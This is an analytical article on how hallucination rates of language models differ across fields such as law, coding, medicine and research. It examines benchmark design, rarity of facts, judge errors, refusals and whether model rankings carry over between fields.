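Studies can avoid artificially chosen questions by using people's own conversations with chatbots. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people check both responses in each of 400 conversations from a public collection. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 responses. They also sorted the conversations into 24 topics by their opening question.

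Error rates were highest for mathematics and for dates and times, at 60% each, followed by AI models and machine learning at 42%. Medicine and health had a rate of 36%, geography and world affairs 32%, and finance 28%. Six topics had a rate of zero, including one that combined philosophy, definitions and legal concepts.

These numbers are too imprecise to rank the topics. Ren and colleagues don't list the number of conversations per topic, but the average is about 17. If six of 17 conversations contain a hallucination, the observed rate is 35%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 59%. That range includes the rates for geography and finance. Even a topic with no hallucinations in 17 conversations could have a true rate of up to 16%.

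Their definition of hallucination is also broader than factual error. For example, when one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead, and the annotators labelled this a hallucination because the response did not match the request. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinated responses contradicted a fact, and those 157 make up 19.6% of all responses. Agreement between annotators was only moderate.

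The conversations date from April to August 2023, and nearly half of the responses came from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. AI was among the worst topics for these models but the best field in the reference audit. The two results come from different generations of models and different tasks (explaining how a chatbot works and listing papers about machine learning), so neither shows that AI is an easy or a difficult field in general.

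### Domains that are really tasks

The widest published ranges tend to come from benchmarks in which each domain is a different task. Ravichander and colleagues report that GPT-4's error rates on HALOGEN range from 4% to 86% across domains. Each rate is the average share of a response's claims that the checker rejected, excluding responses in which the model declined the request. The results date from early 2025 and cover models that were already ageing then.

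| Task | GPT-4 gave an answer | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news articles | 100% | 3% |
| Importing Python packages | 100% | 4% |
| Simplifying a text | 100% | 5% |
| Writing biographies | 95% | 13% |
| Finding references for false claims | 48% | 33% |
| Counting things and listing them | 100% | 63% |
| Listing more things than exist | 39% | 65% |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | 100% | 86% |
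| Describing meetings that never happened | 0% | 100% |

(The stated range leaves out the 3% for summaries, and it covers only the six tasks that a model is supposed to answer.)

The bottom row is GPT-4's best result, though it looks like its worst. GPT-4 almost always correctly denied that the meeting took place. The hallucination score covers only the few responses in which it didn't, and those were wrong by definition.

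The 86% is also misleading because the right answer never varies within a subject, so a model's error rate depends heavily on whether it tends to say yes or no. RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, had an error rate of only 39%, but it is unlikely to know more than GPT-4 about prime numbers, senators and flights.

*HalluScan* (2026) reports an even wider gap between domains, and its labels are just as misleading. Small models had a hallucination rate of 93% in its "scientific" domain and 2.5% in its "commonsense" domain. The "scientific" questions come from TruthfulQA, which was written to make models give wrong answers and covers many subjects besides science. The "commonsense" questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests, so the 2.5% rate is the one for science questions.

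Even when the labels do describe subjects, the type of answer can differ between them. *DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024) tested six older models on short questions in eight domains. In the public part of the test, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 10% of the prompts about the Oscars, 35% about Nobel laureates and 100% about the Australian census. The Nobel questions ask for names, while the census questions ask for exact figures, such as the number of children under five in New South Wales in 2001. All six models got every census prompt wrong, which is strong evidence that they recall exact population figures poorly but very little evidence about how they handle demography as a field.

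### Claims, responses and refusals

HALLUHARD measures hallucination rates per claim in law but per response in coding, so the two rates can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 with reasoning hallucinated in 33.5% of legal claims and 32.2% of coding responses. If each legal response had five claims, and each claim independently had a 33.5% chance of being hallucinated, 87% of legal responses would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.665⁵). Hallucinations probably cluster in some responses, which would lower the figure, but law would still look much worse than coding.

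The choice of unit matters even more when models refuse some prompts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five newer models named software packages that don't exist, using about 40,000 responses from each model. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest rate per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts and a refusal counts as a response without a hallucination. Refusals can change the ranking of fields in the same way. If a model refuses many medical questions and few legal ones, medicine will look safer compared with law when errors are counted per response than when they are counted per claim.

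This study also shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. None of the five models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, invented a package in more than 3.4% of responses. In HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues found that the same model had a hallucination rate of 62.5% in coding. They also counted invented functions and arguments, and they asked about obscure software, such as Scala libraries for a particular way of synchronizing computers. Comparing one study's figure for coding with another study's figure for law could therefore produce almost any gap.

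### Difficult and familiar questions

Designers often keep only the questions that existing models get wrong, as in SimpleQA and the memory test in FACTS. This can hide a real gap between fields. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 history questions and 1,000 tax questions, then keeps only the 200 history questions and 600 tax questions that an older model gets wrong. A newer model gets half of the kept questions wrong in each field and all of the dropped questions right. Its error rate on the kept questions is 50% in both fields, but on the original questions it is 10% in history and 30% in tax.

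| | History | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions kept | 200 | 600 |
| Newer model's errors | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate on the published test | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate on all the questions written | 10% | 30% |

The published test shows no difference between the fields, although the newer model is three times as likely to be wrong about tax. A designer can avoid this problem by publishing the number of questions written and kept in each field.

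Choosing obscure questions also raises the error rate, even if the questions aren't tested on a model first. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HALLUHARD.

Questions that models have seen in training make a field look easier, because a model can repeat a memorized answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for this by rewording benchmark questions. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points in each. The original questions would therefore make law and ethics look easier, relative to other subjects, than the reworded ones do.

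### Judges that make more mistakes in some fields

An automatic judge can create a gap between two fields with the same true error rate. Suppose that 20% of claims are false in both contract law and chemistry, and the judge catches 90% of the false claims in each. In contract law, it wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims. In chemistry, where it has trouble finding the evidence, it wrongly rejects 20%. The measured rates are then

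- **contract law** = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%
- **chemistry** = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 34%

and the entire 12-point gap comes from the judge.

Mistakes by the judge matter most when the measured error rate is low. In HALOGEN, the judge for summaries disagreed with the researchers on 9 of 100 sampled claims, but it recorded an error rate of only 3% for GPT-4, so small differences between tasks at that level mean very little.

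In HALLUHARD, people checked the judge only in research and law. In law, an annotator reviewed 100 of its decisions and agreed with 86% of those about whether the source supported the claim. The annotator could see the judge's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement. In research, the judge agreed with two annotators on 87.9% of claims.

Those figures give a rough limit on how much of the gap could come from the judge. If every disagreement in law were a hallucination that the judge missed, and every disagreement in research were a sound claim that it rejected, the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning would rise from 33.5% to about 48% in law and fall from 75.3% to about 63% in research. A gap of roughly 16 points would remain. There is no such check for medicine or coding.

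### Which gaps hold up

The reference audit is the best evidence that error rates depend on the field itself. It used the same task and scoring rule for every field, and a more lenient rule would probably shrink the gap between fields to less than half its size but not eliminate it. This result applies to references from smaller models without search. The gap between research and law in HALLUHARD is too large for errors by the judge to explain, but differences in how rare the facts are could explain much of it. The comparison between law and coding is not valid because the two are measured in different units. Neither HALOGEN's range nor the order of topics in the 2023 conversations is evidence of how fields differ.

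Error rates can differ as much within a field as between fields. Naser describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. This gap within mental health is about as large as the one between structural engineering and AI in the audit.

The coding questions in HALLUHARD, which were all scored by the same rule, show the same pattern. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of responses about Python and 63.3% of those about Scala, a less widely used language. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates for all four languages tested were between 29% and 35%. A coding test that used only Python would therefore have greatly understated GPT-5's hallucination rate, but would have been fairly accurate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

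## Why do models make more errors in some fields than in others?

Some facts appear in training data millions of times and others once or never. The mix of common and rare facts differs from field to field, which could explain much of the difference in error rates. HALLUHARD's results for programming languages fit this explanation well. Python had the lowest hallucination rate in 15 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested, and it tied for the lowest in another. Programmers have published far more about Python than about Scala or Elixir, so models have had more chances to learn which Python functions exist.

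### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a language model to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on a base model's error rate for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict. Birthdays are an example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's.

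Suppose someone reads 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 are about people who appear only once. An estimate devised by Alan Turing gives the next statement about a 20% chance of being about someone who hasn't appeared yet. A base model has no information about that person's birthday, but pretraining rewards it for stating birthdays about as often as its training documents do. It therefore names a date, and because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, its error rate is at least about 20%.

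A model can memorize every birthday it saw once and still have this error rate. The number of birthdays seen once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the training data.

The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

- **error rate** ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces responses that it gives a probability above 1/*w* and how often those responses occur in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could predict the documents better by rescaling its probabilities.

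The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that questions appear in the test in the same proportions as in the training data. A benchmark that asked about every person equally often would have a larger share of questions about obscure people, so a model's error rate on it could be much higher.

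As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is perfectly calibrated (*δ* = 0) in two fields, the birthdays of athletes and the birthdays of engineers.

| | Athletes | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (*N*) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Birthdays that appear exactly once | 5 million | 30 million |
| Singleton rate (*s*) | 5% | 30% |
| Deduction for possible wrong answers, 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
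| Deduction for sample size | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Lower limit on the error rate | 3.0% | 28.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method with an upper limit on the error rate, which here is 5.1% for athletes and 30.0% for engineers. A model trained that way would have an error rate at least 23 points higher on engineers than on athletes, even though it had memorized everything it saw in both fields. The lower limit alone doesn't prove that the model does better on athletes, since it could do badly on both.

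The deduction for sample size makes the formula useless for small fields. With a million examples, the deduction is 11.8 points, which cancels the limit for athletes. With 10,000, it is 90 points, which cancels the limit for engineers too. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why fields differ than for predicting the error rate in a particular one. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a bound of this kind could help explain why models get some types of facts wrong more often than others.

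Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the idea by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a hallucination rate well below the singleton rate.

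They then trained small language models on artificial biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. But repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut one model's hallucination rate by about 40%, although the original data had the same share of once-seen facts. Developers' training choices can therefore change how much rarity matters, at least in models this small.

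### Facts that follow from rules

Many facts aren't arbitrary, so a model may be able to infer them without having seen them in training. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model has to have seen, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which it can work out. A field such as arithmetic could therefore have a low error rate even if the model had seen very few of its questions.

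They also trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and tested them on materials newer than their training data. Models trained on more facts seen only once found more of the correct formulas. In materials science, then, unfamiliar facts can help a model learn a pattern that extends to new cases, but no such pattern would help it recall when a Colombian municipality was founded.

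Kalai and colleagues describe other causes of error that could vary by field. A model can repeat falsehoods from its training data, especially in fields full of popular misconceptions. It can also be bad at a particular type of problem, such as counting letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, while a reasoning model from the same company could spell the word out and count correctly. Training DeepSeek-V3 on more documents about the word might not have fixed its mistake.

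### Later training and abstention

The once-seen-fact bound applies to base models, but most people use post-trained models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors by answering only questions from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model wouldn't be calibrated, because it would state far fewer facts than its training documents do, so it could have an error rate of zero without violating the bound.

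Post-training can move a model in that direction, but it can also teach the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on these tests rewards it for guessing.

Without a search tool, a model cannot supply an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data, so it has to abstain or guess. Missing facts therefore limit its accuracy, but its error rate also depends on how often it abstains. Suppose a model can recall every birthday in its training data, and that 5% of the questions about athletes and 30% of those about engineers concern people missing from that data. If it always guesses for the missing athletes but abstains on nine out of ten of the missing engineers, its error rate is about 5% for athletes and 3% for engineers,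 which makes engineers look like the safer subject even though the model can recall fewer of their birthdays.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) compares what models produce about 600 entities in three groups, from obscure to well known. For GPT-5.4, rarity mainly reduced how many of the known facts it produced. That share rose from 24% for the most obscure group to 39% for the best-known group, while the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. DeepSeek V3.2's share of correct statements rose more, from 51% to 63%.

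### Citation counts and research topics

A scientific paper's citation count is a convenient measure of its rarity, because a paper with many citations appears in many reference lists. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics and checked all 100 records by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that don't exist.

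Accuracy was highest for vision transformers and diffusion models, two methods used with images, and lowest for graph transformers and LoRA, a way of adapting a model with little compute. Niimi suggests that the topics with higher accuracy had more famous papers. Among the records of real papers, those for more-cited papers were closer to the true records (r = 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count), and those for papers with more than about 1,200 citations were often nearly perfect.

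Niimi also scored each record from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for a completely correct one. Records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25, and those below it averaged 0.73. Much of this gap may come from the 17 invented papers, which score zero and have no citations. The averages fit the totals only if they include all 100 records, so the invented papers were presumably all counted in the lower group. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.09.

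The study supports rarity as an explanation but doesn't distinguish its effect from that of field. All 20 topics are in computer science, each has only five records, and Niimi analysed topics and citation counts separately. Distinguishing the two effects would require comparing papers with similar citation counts in different fields.

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) controls how popular the entities in its test are. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for obscure ones. Accuracy still depended on the subject, and different models tended to be less accurate on the same subjects.

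*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) likewise finds that some domains are easier or harder than the fame of their entities would predict, with fame measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each entity. Its explanation is that people mention some types of fact more than others. For example, a bridge can be famous even though few pages give its opening date. Niimi found a similar difference within single references. Titles and first authors were more often correct for highly cited papers, but the accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to citation count (r = 0.04).

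An apparent effect of subject could therefore be an effect of rarity that the chosen measure missed. This is quite likely, because the usual measures of rarity don't agree closely. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), an entity's frequency in Wikipedia's text correlated at only 0.31 to 0.41 with its page views and with the number of facts that pointed to it in a database.

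### Obscure and invented items

In their short-question test, Fan and colleagues made rarity more similar across fields by asking only about things that are obscure or don't exist. Art and research papers each had one set of questions about obscure items and another about invented ones, and both sets used the same question templates. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations, and the obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The geography, history and science sets asked about facts that were either extremely obscure or invented.

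The experiment found no clear dependence on field, which is what one would expect if rarity explained most of the differences. But with only 50 questions per set, a gap as large as the 24 points in the reference audit would be statistically significant only about 70% of the time. The experiment therefore provides modest evidence against a very large effect of field and almost none for or against a moderate one. Testing more models on the same questions wouldn't fix this, because a set that happens to be easy will probably be easy for all of them.

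The difference between obscure and invented items was clearer. In both art and research, models tended to give wrong answers about obscure items and abstain on invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure painting has some chance of being right because the painting has left a few traces in the training data, whereas an invented one has left none.

Errors don't have to keep increasing as facts become rarer. A model may be most likely to go wrong when it has seen a name but not the fact being asked about. If so, a field full of half-familiar names, such as those of minor painters, could have a higher error rate than one full of names the model has never seen. The pattern also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

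### Errors on facts in the training data

Rarity can't be the whole explanation if models also make errors on facts in their training data. Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of text of the kind used in pretraining for the sources of errors on HALOGEN, and sorted the errors into three types.

| Type | What the training data contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | A page gives a senator's college, but the model names another |
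| B | A false statement, or a true one that misleads out of context | A model imports a "package" that was only a file in someone's own project |
| C | Neither | A model makes up a package name that appears nowhere in the data |

An error can be both Type A and Type B if the data contain conflicting statements.

Between 38% and 72% of the invented software package names appeared in the text collections, depending on the model. Some were old packages that no longer exist, and others were functions inside a real package or names from another programming language. The collections often contained the correct college for a senator, so many of the errors about senators were Type A. When models described meetings between historical figures who never met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating a false story.

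These results show that the cause of errors can differ from one task to another, but the percentages are rough. Of the models whose invented package names Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo had public training data, and it had the lowest share of matches, at 28 of 73 names. For the others, they searched a stand-in, such as the public web collection C4 for the Llama models. Some invented names, such as "container" and "my_class", would also appear in almost any large collection, whether or not the model had learned them as packages.

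Type A errors could also involve rare facts, because the classification depends on whether a fact is present, not on how often it appears. A senator's college, for example, could appear on only one page among billions.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models had stored the facts they got wrong. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that point and asked it to complete the fact. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked questions without the article, in two wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

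GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The scoring rule exaggerates the difference between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The gap between popular and rare facts is harder to dismiss, since the same rule applied to both. Rarity seems to matter for these models mainly because it makes a stored fact harder to retrieve. Turning on reasoning could therefore shrink a gap between two fields without changing what the model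 has stored. Facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover may still be missing from the model altogether.

A model can make fewer errors overall on popular subjects but more errors of one kind. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B was wrong about 95% of the time on the least popular subjects and 48% on the most popular. But errors in which its internal activity resembled correct recall rose from 1% on the least popular subjects to 14% on the most popular. Niimi describes a possible example, in which GPT-4.1 combined the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks with a title that sounded like a survey of such networks.

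### Comparing fields at the same level of rarity

If error rates differ between subjects partly because some subjects' facts are rarer, a test has to include both common and rare facts in every subject and control the share of each. Otherwise, a model that is equally good at geography and law could seem worse at law because the designer chose rarer facts there.

| | Geography | Law |
|---|---|---|
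| Error rate on common facts | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate on rare facts | 50% | 50% |
| Share of rare facts in the test | 20% | 80% |
| Overall error rate | 18% | 42% |
| Overall error rate if half the facts are rare | 30% | 30% |

The 24-point gap disappears when both subjects have the same share of rare facts. If a gap remained, it could reflect the subject, the type of fact or a flaw in the measure of rarity. A designer could narrow down the cause by checking whether the gap remains under a second measure of rarity.

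For a model with public training data, an evaluator can count mentions of an entity directly. *LUMOS* (2026) searches the pretraining text for each entity's name and takes its rare entities from those that appear exactly once. But even an exact count can mislead, because a page can mention a judge without including where the judge studied.

Other designers look for rare facts on purpose. For one part of its test, *PRISM* (2026) scores candidate domains partly by how poorly three public collections of training text cover them. This finds errors efficiently, but a high error rate in the chosen domains can't show that their subjects are inherently difficult.

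Giving every subject the same share of rare facts makes the comparison between subjects fairer, but the resulting error rates don't predict how often a model will be wrong in use. If 90% of the legal questions people ask concern common facts, the model in the table would get 14% of all legal questions wrong, not 30%. If designers publish separate error rates for common and rare facts, readers can adjust for their own mix of questions.

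## Does a result in one field carry over to another?

An evaluator who has tested a model on law but not on medicine may want to predict the medical result from the legal one. That result could be the model's error rate, its rank among other models, or the effect of a change such as turning on web search. HALLUHARD, by Fan and colleagues, is useful for checking all three because it reports error rates for the same models in four fields. The error rates differed greatly between fields, but the models' rankings were similar. Web search had a large effect in some fields and no detectable effect in others.

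### Error rates

In HALLUHARD, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 44.8% in law and 25.7% in coding, while DeepSeek-Reasoner's rates were 55.7% and 74.6%. The coding rate was about 19 points below the law rate for the first model and about 19 points above it for the second, so no fixed adjustment would turn a law rate into a coding rate. HALLUHARD measured law per claim and coding per response, but this difference should push every model's coding rate in the same direction, so it doesn't explain why the two models' gaps run in opposite directions.

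Law and research are easier to compare because both rates are per claim. A straight line fits the 15 configurations without web search quite well:

- **research rate** = 63.9 + 0.44 × law rate (both in percent)

The line comes within five points of every configuration's actual research rate. For a new model with a rate of 50% in law, it predicts a research rate of about 86%. An evaluator can only draw such a line after testing other models in both fields, and it may not hold for a different kind of system. With web search on, Claude Opus 4.5 had a law rate of 33.0%, for which the line predicts a research rate of 78%, but the actual rate was 29.6%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search, the line predicts 79%, and the actual rate was 52.6%.

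### Rankings in law and coding

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how similar the rankings of the same models are in two fields. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It uses only the order of the rates, so law and coding can be compared even though they have different units.

The calculation ranks the models from lowest to highest hallucination rate in each field, then squares the difference between each model's two ranks. This table shows these steps for the 15 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested without web search.

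| Model | Rank in law | Rank in coding | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 9 | 15 | −6 | 36 |
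| DeepSeek-Chat | 10 | 13 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 with reasoning | 13 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2 with reasoning | 14 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 76. With *n* = 15 models, the correlation is

- **ρ** = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 456/3,360 = 0.86

The correlation is strong. The 15 configurations form 105 pairs, and in 90 of them the configuration with the lower rate in law also had the lower rate in coding. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek's two models, which both ranked lower in coding than in law. Without them, the correlation is 0.96.

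The same calculation for the other pairs of fields, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks, gives these correlations:

| | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Research | | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | | | 0.72 |

All six are high, including the 0.95 for law and research, where every configuration's rates in the two fields differed by more than 19 points. The three lowest all involve coding, which also had its own type of question and scoring rule, so the subject may not be why they are lower.

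### Related models and close contests

The 15 configurations are not independent evidence. Six are versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and some differ only in whether reasoning is switched on. If OpenAI's training methods help equally in law and coding, each of those six will tend to rank similarly in both fields, and including them all in the correlation will count the same fact several times.

As a check, the comparison can be limited to one model from each of the six developers: GPT-5.2 with reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7. These six models rank in the same order in law, research and medicine. But the correlation between law and coding is only 0.66, and unrelated rankings of six models would reach that level by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence that rankings carry over is therefore much stronger among the three fields with cited claims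 than between those fields and coding.

A high correlation across a wide range of models is also little help in ranking the best few. GPT-5-nano is worse than GPT-5.2 at nearly everything, so pairs like that are easy to put in the right order. Among the five configurations with the lowest rates in law, the correlation between law and medicine is −0.10. Five is too few for a reliable figure, but someone choosing between leading models for medical use would have learned almost nothing from their order in law.

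Model size probably explains part of the agreement between fields. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured agreement between 19 reasoning tasks, using scores from a public leaderboard of open models. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list.

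Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task's score from the model's parameter count, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means that the better of two models on one task is also better on another about 73% of the time. At 0.48, it is about 67%. For a buyer comparing two models of similar size, a result on one task is therefore likely to be a weaker guide to performance on another than the raw correlation suggests.

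These tasks test reasoning rather than recall of facts, so the exact figures may not apply to factuality. General ability can also be a poor guide to factual reliability. In the 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on a broad index of model ability but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general scores, did much better on AA-Omniscience.

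### Weaker correlations in HALOGEN

Ravichander and colleagues ranked 14 models on each HALOGEN task and concluded that no single domain strongly predicts how much a model will hallucinate in the others. This conclusion is more pessimistic than the one that one would draw from the HALLUHARD figures.

They ranked the models by a "utility score". On tasks that a model should answer, this is the average share of its claims that the checker accepted, with a refusal counting as zero. On tasks that it should refuse, it is the share of prompts that it did refuse. The scores they published give the following rank correlations with writing biographies:

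| Task | Rank correlation with biographies |
|---|---|
| Counting things and listing them | 0.95 |
| Simplifying a text | 0.77 |
| Summarizing news articles | 0.73 |
| Finding references for false claims | 0.52 |
| Describing meetings that never happened | 0.44 |
| Listing more things than exist | 0.33 |
| Importing Python packages | −0.07 |
| Answering yes or no, with reasons | −0.34 |

The top row is surprisingly high. A typical counting prompt asks the model to list the planets in the solar system that start with the letter M and say how many there are. Like writing a biography, this requires the model to recall and state facts about named things, though the subjects have little in common.

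Most of the weak correlations have explanations other than subject. Three of the tasks test whether a model refuses, which depends partly on how its developer trained it. The correlation between biographies and references is 0.52, but it rises to 0.90 without Alpaca 7B, a small early model. Alpaca was the worst of the 14 models at biographies but had the best score for references, because it answered only 3% of the requests.

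For Python packages, all 14 models scored between 0.91 and 0.96, so very small differences decide the ranking. Alpaca tied for the best score here too, although Ravichander and colleagues note that it did not often write useful programs. In the yes-or-no task, where the answers are fixed, the ranking depends heavily on which answer a model prefers.

HALOGEN therefore provides good evidence that a ranking may not carry over from one *task* to another, but much less evidence about whether it carries over from one subject to another. The same is true of an earlier study, *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which scored long answers from 16 models. It found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, did not necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as giving long answers to questions.

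Alpaca's result also shows that a ranking depends on how the score treats refusals. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, presumably because it abstains on almost everything it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its broad index of model ability, with accuracy counting for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. To test whether a ranking carries over, an evaluator should calculate the correlation between fields separately for each measure, since a model's tendency to abstain could carry over even when its knowledge doesn't.

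### Different leaders in different fields

In November 2025, models from three developers led the six domains of AA-Omniscience, according to Jackson and colleagues.

| Domain | Leading model, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

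Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but 16th overall out of 36 models. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who need specialized knowledge should choose a model by its results in their own domain.

The leading model can differ between fields even when the rankings are strongly correlated. In HALLUHARD, without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had the lowest hallucination rate in law and research, the same model without reasoning had the lowest in medicine, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest in coding. Yet the rank correlation between each pair of fields was at least 0.72. A rank correlation summarizes the order of all the models, while a difference of one or two points can change which model comes first.

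Some of the changes of leader between domains in AA-Omniscience could also be due to chance. Only three models scored above zero overall, and the best scored 4.8, so the top three were less than five points apart. Domains averaged about 1,000 questions, so the domain score of a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a margin of error of about five points either way. Jackson and colleagues got almost identical scores when they repeated the test ten times, but they used the same questions each time. A new set of health questions could have put a different model first.

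Newer models have since replaced all three leaders at the top of the overall ranking, where scores have sometimes been just as close. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. The leaderboard colours each domain's scores separately, from red for the lowest to green for the highest. This makes it easy to see which models are ahead in law, but not whether models in general do better in law than in health.

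Model rankings can also change within a domain. According to the website Aigazine, Claude Opus 4.5 led on Python questions in early 2026 with a score of 56, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 34. On JavaScript questions, Gemini 3 Pro led with 56 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50. The model ranked best at software engineering may therefore not be the best one for someone who writes only JavaScript.

### Fields that are hard for every model

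Two models can find the same fields difficult and still rank differently in each. Here is an example with invented accuracy scores:

| | Medicine | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 75% | 65% |

Model A and Model B both do worse on film than on medicine, but Model A leads in medicine and Model B leads in film. Knowing that film is the harder field is therefore not enough to choose a model for it.

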